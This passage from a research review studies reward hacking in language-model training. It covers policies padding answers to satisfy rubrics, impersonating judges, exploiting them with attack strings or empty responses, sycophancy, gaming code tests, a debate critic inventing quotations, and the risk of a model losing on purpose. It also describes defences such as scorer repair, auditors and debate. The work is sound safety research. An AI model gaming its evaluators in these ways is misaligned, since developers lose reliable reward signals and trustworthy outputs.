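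Scores on HealthBench, an external set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, support the difference between the judges. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor on the panel, graded the answers. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25% of the gain, but the scores in their table give 19%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. The researchers ran each combination of policy, field and judge only once, so chance variation between training runs could explain some of the difference.

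### Three recurring judging errors

Mahmoud and colleagues then collected all 53,447 false credits from the four runs. A language model described why the judge had gone wrong in each case, and another sorted the descriptions into three groups.

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, it gave two symptoms where the rubric asked for three.
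- In 34.6%, the answer never stated what the criterion required, and the judge inferred it. A recommendation without the required reason is one example.
- In 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea, but did not make the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. A fuzzer could therefore test for these errors before training by deleting one part of a correct answer, removing a reason, or replacing a specific claim with a general one.

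Clearer instructions may not help much. The grading prompt already required every part of a criterion to be met for credit, but the judge's most common error was still giving credit when only half of a two-part criterion was met. Splitting such criteria into separate ones seems more promising, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

The *self-internalization gap* is a signal that takes less compute and does not require a teacher. It measures how much the policy's writing still depends on being given the rubric, which the policy does not receive in training.

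1. Add the rubric to the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test question.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives to these answers with the rubric in view.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same answers.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it:

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}.$$

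If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, then $\Delta = -0.4$, and a typical token is $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as probable when the policy can see the rubric. As the policy learns to cover the rubric's points without seeing it, $\Delta$ rises toward zero.

The answers a model writes when it can see the rubric are a good target for the answers it writes without it. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.25 without the rubric and 0.75 with it. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. If the model starts to learn tricks instead of writing better answers, its answers without the rubric should stop getting closer to those written with it.

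In all four runs, $\Delta$ followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Both curves rise early in training, which makes a high correlation easy to achieve, so the position of the peak is better evidence. $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run. GPT-4o-mini's own score was highest at or near the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop. Across the three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the highest $\Delta$ lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score. Choosing by the training judge's score lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points, which is not a large loss either.

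Answer length does not explain the pattern. Longer answers could have closed the gap, since the stock phrases in them are easy to predict, but answers grew most under the weak judge, where $\Delta$ stalled or reversed. Mahmoud and colleagues also checked that the answers written with the rubric in view stayed good throughout the weak-judge runs, since the gap could also close if those answers got worse.

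The signal shows when progress stops but not which criteria the judge credits wrongly, so it doesn't help much with repairs. A developer also recognizes the peak only after training has passed it. Because $\Delta$ compares the policy with answers written to satisfy the rubric, it can't detect anything that the rubric leaves out. Under the strong judge, $\Delta$ kept improving until the end of training, even though the policy had become worse in ways the rubric did not measure.

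### What no teacher with the same rubric can see

Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original model's answers with those of the final medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The panel models also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

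| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A stronger teacher will catch the scorer crediting a claim that the answer does not make, but it will not catch a loophole in the rubric they share. If an answer contains everything on the rubric's list, along with padding and mistakes that the list does not mention, the teacher will credit it too.

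About 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that required something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% was on criteria that had the judge check correctness or the absence of something bad. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. These are correlations, and nobody has yet trained a second policy with a more balanced rubric to see whether these problems disappear.

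Even without a rubric, the comparison's instructions asked the models to rate conciseness, pay special attention to factual errors, and mark down an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong. These demands are reasonable, but they happen to target the trained policy's weaknesses, and no human experts compared the same pairs. The effect was much smaller on HealthBench questions, where overall quality fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02.

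A stronger judge still reduced the decline in overall quality. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. (The 0.95 differs slightly from the table because these figures come from a separate analysis of all four runs.) In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. But even the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with its original model when the judges had no rubric.

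A developer who trains with a rubric should therefore have the teacher grade some answers without the rubric at each checkpoint, preferably beside the original model's answers to the same prompts. If the teacher's scores with the rubric rise while its preference without the rubric shifts back toward the original model's answers, the rubric needs repair. Automatic repair can add missing criteria, but listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way an answer can mislead.

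### Rubrics tested against known violations

When judges with and without a rubric disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is right. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty. Each of its 169 tasks supplies a set of documents and asks for a conclusion that they don't support, so no honest answer can give that conclusion. A *certificate*, written before anyone generates a rubric, lists what an honest answer must say and which claims it must not make.

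One task requires an exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents report no prevention trials. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model awarded full marks on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. The judge applied the rubric as written, giving 100 out of 100 to an attacking model that answered 0.0% and 36 to an honest answer explaining that the documents give no such probability.

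Qin and colleagues tested eleven models as rubric writers. Each model wrote a rubric for each task from the question and documents, without seeing the certificate. Claude Opus 5 then wrote an answer designed to score as high as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded it alongside a prepared honest answer. The rubric counted as exploited if the attacking answer scored at least as high as the honest one and violated the certificate.

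Attackers exploited 8% to 26% of the rubrics on 150 tasks. They exploited 36% to 98% on 45 hard tasks, chosen because rubrics from at least two of three reference models had failed on them. On those 45, attackers never exploited rubrics made directly from the certificates. This result is partly circular because the same certificates defined the violations, but it shows that a rubric can reward the honest answer to such questions. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rates for three of the models, from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36% and 67% to 49%. Only the last drop was larger than chance would easily explain.

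Qin and colleagues regraded 60 cases with three Claude models to see whether the judge was at fault. Changing the judge altered which answer scored higher in four cases but none of the 60 exploit verdicts, which fits the explanation that the rubrics were at fault. However, the attacking answer violated the certificate in only 10 cases. In the other 50, it could not have counted as an exploit under any judge.

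An ordinary policy may not find these gaps quickly. In a small test without an attacker, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks, and the answers were scored with a generated rubric. Thirteen tasks had at least one honest answer, and the highest-scoring answer was honest for all 13. Claude Sonnet wrote no honest answers to the other five tasks. Choosing the highest-scoring of five answers optimizes against a rubric far less than training does, so this result does not show that a trained policy would stay honest.

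Tasks with certificates would be useful alongside the fixed prompts in a monitoring set, since they can expose a gap that the teacher shares with the scorer. But a model must decide whether an answer violates the certificate, and that decision matters more than the choice of judge. When Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the model that checked the certificates, the exploitation rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. A developer who uses such tasks during training should use the same checking model for every checkpoint, because a change of checking model could look like a change in the policy.

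## How hardened scorers fare against new exploits

A repaired scorer can pass every test and still have loopholes. Suppose it rejects all 300 bad outputs in a test. If its true false-positive rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be $0.99^{300} = 4.9\%$, so the developer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. (If a scorer rejects all $n$ bad outputs, the bound is roughly $3/n$.) This bound applies only to outputs drawn the same way. If all 300 are variations on one exploit, the result gives no bound for other exploits.

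Testing the scorer on the policy's own outputs helps, but training samples far more outputs than the test does. Suppose the policy writes a certain exploit once in 10,000 outputs. The chance that it appears at least once in $n$ outputs is $1 - 0.9999^n$, which is 3% for 300 test outputs and 55% for a short training run of 8,000. If the scorer accepts the exploit, training makes the policy produce it more often.

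A single chance exploit is rarely enough to start this growth. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, exploits took hold only after the judge had rewarded them 234 to 804 times. Each run had 76,800 responses, so without reinforcement, an exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have appeared only about eight times, compared with about 100 times in a run of a million responses.

A repair also doesn't have to reduce an exploit's false-positive rate to zero. The training method favours responses that score above average, so an exploit spreads only if the scorer accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. In one run, the judge accepted 26% of the starting policy's responses and 30% of those that imitated a system message. Lyu and colleagues had predicted that this exploit would take hold first, but its advantage was so small that it stayed rare. On tasks where the policy almost never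 succeeds, however, the average is near zero, and even a 5% false-positive rate gives an exploit an advantage.

### Strings that the repair did not cover

Tests of a repaired scorer differ in how far they go beyond the exploits the developer already knows. From the weakest evidence to the strongest, they are:

1. new strings of a class that the repair covered;
2. strings from classes that the repair did not cover;
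3. a fresh search for exploits after the repair;
4. training a policy with the repaired scorer.

Li and colleagues, who search for exploits among a model's likely continuations, ran versions of all four. They started with Master-RM, the judge that Zhao and colleagues had retrained on truncated solutions. It accepted Zhao's ten test strings on at most 0.02% of questions in each of four datasets. It accepted at least one of a large set of strings from the search on 2% of questions in two datasets and 9% to 10% in the other two. That is still a good result given how many strings were tried, but the original test had made the judge look almost perfect.

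They then retrained the Llama-based Omni-Judge with 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in varied formats, and half were bad responses, many containing strings from a pool of 265 found on Llama models. They tested the retrained judge with those 265 strings and another 572 found on other model families.

| Strings used for retraining | Llama strings accepted | Other families' strings accepted | Correct answers accepted |
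|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 30.4% | 98.5% |
| All 265, in their natural proportions | 0.0% | 32.3% | 100% |
| All 265, with equal exposure to nine classes | 0.2% | 10.0% | 100% |
| 5, from five classes | 0.0% | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| 10, covering all nine classes | 0.1% | 4.0% | 100% |
| 20, spread over the classes | 0.0% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 50, spread over the classes | 0.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| The 10 that had worked on the most questions | 1.3% | 98.2% | 100% |
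| Zhao's 10 hand-picked strings | 0.5% | 15.0% | 100% |

Every repair passed the first, easier kind of test. Retraining on ten strings blocked nearly all 265 Llama strings, including the 255 the judge had not seen. But results on other families' strings ranged from 1.3% to 99.9%, so the easier test did not show which repairs would work on the harder one.

The nine classes explain much of the difference between the two repairs that used all 265 strings. Short ordinary strings and chat-formatting headers made up 230 of the 265, while the five rarest classes had two strings each. One rare class, which imitates the heading that introduces the reference answer, caused 99% of the errors that remained on the most varied dataset after retraining in natural proportions. Giving every class equal exposure raised each two-string class from under 1% of the exploit examples to 11%. Because the retraining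 data contained these rare classes, the test only partly measures how the scorers handle new classes.

The failure with 50 strings is harder to explain. Li and colleagues blame the mix, because 41 of the 50 came from two classes. But the full pool was even more lopsided, and retraining on it in natural proportions gave an error rate of only 32.3%. Each row comes from a single retraining run, so chance may have contributed. When they repeated the experiment with 5 to 50 strings on a judge built on Qwen2.5-7B, the error rate stayed between 0.5% and 1.0%. A developer can't assume that retraining on more exploits makes a better repair, and should set aside some exploits from a different source to test it.

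### Searching again after the repair

Li and colleagues reran their search on two general-purpose models with a different random seed and found 3,954 new strings. These fooled the better of the two fully retrained versions of Omni-Judge on 12.3% of questions and the other on 31.0%, close to the earlier results. The retrained Qwen3-30B had accepted other families' strings on only 0.4% of questions, but it accepted the new ones on 10.3%. Part of the rise must come from the size of the new set, since every additional string is another chance to fool the judge.

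Direct searches of the repaired judges found no working strings in 50 attempts on Omni-Judge and 807 on Qwen3-30B. However, strings found on other models still worked on Qwen3-30B for one question in ten, so the failed search did not show that its loopholes were gone. Direct search had never been much use on Omni-Judge, where even before the repair it found only strings that worked on a single question each. A fresh search should therefore cover other models as well as the repaired scorer, particularly models related to the policy.

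### Training with a repaired judge

For the strongest test, Li and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, using Qwen3-30B as the judge. Each run had 8,000 outputs and counted as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones. The repaired judge was the version retrained on strings in their natural proportions.

| Problems | Judge | Collapsed runs | Median wrong outputs accepted per run | Share of accepted outputs that were right |
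|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Original | 5 of 10 | 168 | 52.5% |
| MATH | Repaired | 0 of 10 | 40 | 87.9% |
| GSM8K | Original | 3 of 10 | 86 | 78.6% |
| GSM8K | Repaired | 0 of 10 | 17 | 96.7% |

Most of the original judge's errors were acceptances of empty responses. Across both datasets, it accepted 11,594 of them, while the repaired judge accepted 74. The retraining had targeted other strings, so in this case the protection extended to an exploit that the policy found on its own.

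The difference in collapses, three against none, could easily be chance, although the lower error counts on both datasets suggest that the repair helped. Ten runs without a collapse show only that the true collapse rate is probably below 26%, by the same calculation as for the 300 clean tests.

For two other judges, tests with attack strings poorly predicted what happened in training. Before its repair, Omni-Judge accepted bad responses on 96.5% to 99.8% of questions in three of the four datasets when the strings replaced the answer. It did not collapse in training, however, because the small policy never wrote the chat-formatting strings that caused its errors. General-verifier had error rates below 4% on nearly all the strings found on other models, but it collapsed in all five training runs and accepted about 4,000 wrong outputs in each. When a response broke off before giving an answer,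 this judge generated an answer in its own reasoning and then approved it. Testing it on a few hundred truncated solutions might have revealed this flaw, which no list of attack strings would have exposed.

A scorer hardened against one exploit may still be open to others. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with one exploit blocked by a rule, and the policy still exploited the judge in all four. In two of these runs, the blocked exploit was the one that had first taken hold originally, and another replaced it after a delay of only 10 and 20 training steps. Checkers for computer tasks can have the same problem. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a single task that agents could cheat on in three separate ways, using fake software packages, fake processes or fake programs. This is why Zhong and colleagues keep attacking after each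 repair, and their result on published exploits, a fall from 62% to 0%, reflects many repairs.

All these training runs used small policies and mathematics problems. Li and colleagues also tried a policy with 7 billion parameters, but only with the unrepaired Qwen3-30B as the judge. This policy solved more problems and exploited the judge less. The judge accepted 96 to 191 wrong outputs in each of three runs. A larger policy can write more kinds of text, so it might find exploits that the small one could not.

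### Which protection carries over between attacks

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* compares several kinds of adversarial training on the same attacks. Three of the attacks on the reward model tried to edit a bad response until it outscored a good one, with up to 512 rounds of edits and 256 candidates per round. The first added typing errors and shuffled words, the second used the model's gradients to choose word swaps, and the third used plausible replacement words suggested by another language model. The fourth attack added an unrelated sentence to a good response and counted any rise in score as a success. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

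| Reward model trained against | Typing errors and shuffles | Gradient-chosen swaps | Plausible word swaps | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Typing errors and shuffles | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-chosen swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Small changes to the model's internal word representations | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
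| Unrelated sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| All of these | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training against one kind of edit gave some protection against the others, but only training against added sentences made that attack nearly always fail. Protection carried over less well in rerankers, models that sort search results by relevance. Training them against typing errors slightly raised the success rate of added sentences, from 21.1% to 23.0%, and training them against added sentences slightly raised the success rate of typing errors. Combining the methods usually worked best.

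No method did much against plausible word swaps, the edits most like ordinary writing, though the combined training made them harder, raising the average number of editing rounds from 49 to 83. These success rates overstate the danger, because a policy in training doesn't search more than 100,000 candidates for one response. Training policies with the combined reward model improved their responses modestly. An LLM judge preferred them to those of ordinarily trained policies in about 46% of comparisons and preferred the ordinarily trained policies' responses in 39% to 43%.

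A developer who can't retrain a judge can still filter its inputs or change its prompt. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind AdvJudge-Zero, compared eight such defences using a test framework called RobustJudge. The results below come from judging translations. With no defence, about 60% of attacks raised the score by more than the text had improved, if it had improved at all.

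| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Normal judging preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting words into unusual pieces | 17% | 30% |
| Rejecting improbable text, measured in short windows | 22% | 40% |
| Asking another language model to detect attacks | 27% | 67% |
| Rejecting improbable text, measured over the whole response | 28% | 43% |
| Separating instructions from responses with reserved markers | 60% | 84% |
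| Putting delimiters around the response | 61% | 93% |
| Warning the judge about attacks | 62% | 93% |
| Repeating the instructions after the response | 64% | 92% |

For the three methods that reject inputs, the last column is the share of harmless responses they let through. For the others, it measures how well the judge kept its normal scores. The defences that stopped many attacks also disrupted much of the normal judging, and the prompt changes had almost no effect.

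The researchers consider the language-model detector the best compromise. It scores 30.3%, the lowest of the eight defences, on their combined measure, which averages the share of attacks that succeed and the share of normal judging lost. But an undefended judge loses no normal judging, so it would score about $60\%/2 = 30\%$. None of the defences clearly beats having no defence, unless the developer cares more about stopping attacks than about rejecting good answers. Filters for improbable text would probably also miss the AdvJudge-Zero strings, because language models assign them fairly high probability.

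### Keeping an adversary active during training

If every fixed scorer has loopholes that a policy may eventually find, the obvious response is to keep looking for them while the policy trains. Three recent methods do this to some extent, but only one has an adversary that keeps learning alongside the policy.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing* is the method of Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They first train two models against a fixed reward model. The *Hacker* writes responses that score high, and the *Auditor* reads the reward model's internal numbers and estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuine. The Hacker earns less when the Auditor catches it, so both improve. The Auditor then corrects the reward $R$ while the real policy trains:

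$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}.$$

In a test on high-scoring responses, $A$ averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, a response with $A = 0.89$ keeps 79% of its reward, and one with $A = 0.21$ keeps 4%.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the task.

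| Training | Sycophancy | Code gaming | Average summary length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% | 142 tokens |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% | 341 tokens |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% | 198 tokens |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% | 184 tokens |
| Reward corrected by the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 157 tokens |

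The last two rows use the same Hacker, so the Auditor adds something that retraining on the Hacker's responses does not. Beigi and colleagues keep the Auditor fixed while the policy trains, and argue that it can withstand an ordinary policy because the Hacker was trained to evade it. But the policy also gets a higher reward when it evades the Auditor, so the combined reward is another fixed scorer that may have loopholes of its own.

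The Auditor is also weaker on exploits unlike those it trained on. Beigi and colleagues measured how often it rated a genuine response above an exploit, where 50% is chance. An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or length did so 75% to 77% of the time when tested on the other. When either the training or the test exploit was code gaming, the rate was 55% to 62%. When used during model training, an Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code gaming reduced it to 19.6%. The method also requires access to the reward model's internal numbers and a reliable set of genuine responses for training.

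*ARES* searches for harmful requests and repairs the reward model before training the policy. The search succeeded 63.5% of the time before repairs and 4.3% of the time after one round. That rate counts failures of either model, so it doesn't show how much the reward model alone improved. The search also builds its requests from a fixed list of topics, personas, goals and tactics, so a repair learned from that list should do well on test requests built from the same list.

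The repaired policy responded safely to 95% of requests in HarmBench, an outside set of harmful requests, up from 75%. It also refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 7%, and that figure reached 19% when the researchers left out the training data meant to prevent such refusals. They searched only for safety failures, and the search ends before the policy starts training. Continuing the search would mean repeating the cycle, which takes about 13 hours per round on eight A100s.

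Debate training, which Brown-Cohen and Kenton tested with colleagues at Google DeepMind, keeps the adversary learning. One model acts as both a generator, which solves a mathematics problem, and a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker, fixed judge reads both texts and votes eight times on whether the answer is right. The generator earns the share $r$ of votes in its favour, and the critic earns $1 - r$. The critic therefore earns more by exposing new tricks as the generator discovers them.

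Without a critic, the policy soon learned to impersonate the judge or write comments on its own solution. About 90% of its outputs did this 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%, only slightly above the 72.6% peak without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stable accuracy is more valuable than the higher peak, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

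The critic also had to be trained, since fixed critics did no better than no critic in preliminary tests. A rebuttal from the generator after the critique also helped when the judge was very weak. This weak judge could not reason and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. With the rebuttal, its accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critique alone.

But the critic found loopholes in the judge as well. In early experiments without a length limit, its critiques grew longer, it won almost every debate, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. Even then, it used bold type and capitals, and it invented quotations when paired with the weakened judge. Instructing it to be honest did not change what it learned. Brown-Cohen and Kenton regard some of this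 as acceptable because only the generator's first answer matters once training is over. But a misleading critic can still cause a correct answer to lose its reward. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which the paper cites, accuracy improved but exploitation of the judge got worse, so the benefit depends on the setup.

Debate also depends on both roles trying to win. If the model learned to lose on purpose as the critic, the judge would get no useful criticism. The training reward discourages this at the start, but it is not guaranteed to work on a model that already has other aims. The experiments cover only mathematics problems with known answers, which made it possible to measure the judge's errors. For writing or open-ended research, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model, kept out of training, in place of known answers. Any exploit that fooled both this model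 and the judge would then go unnoticed.
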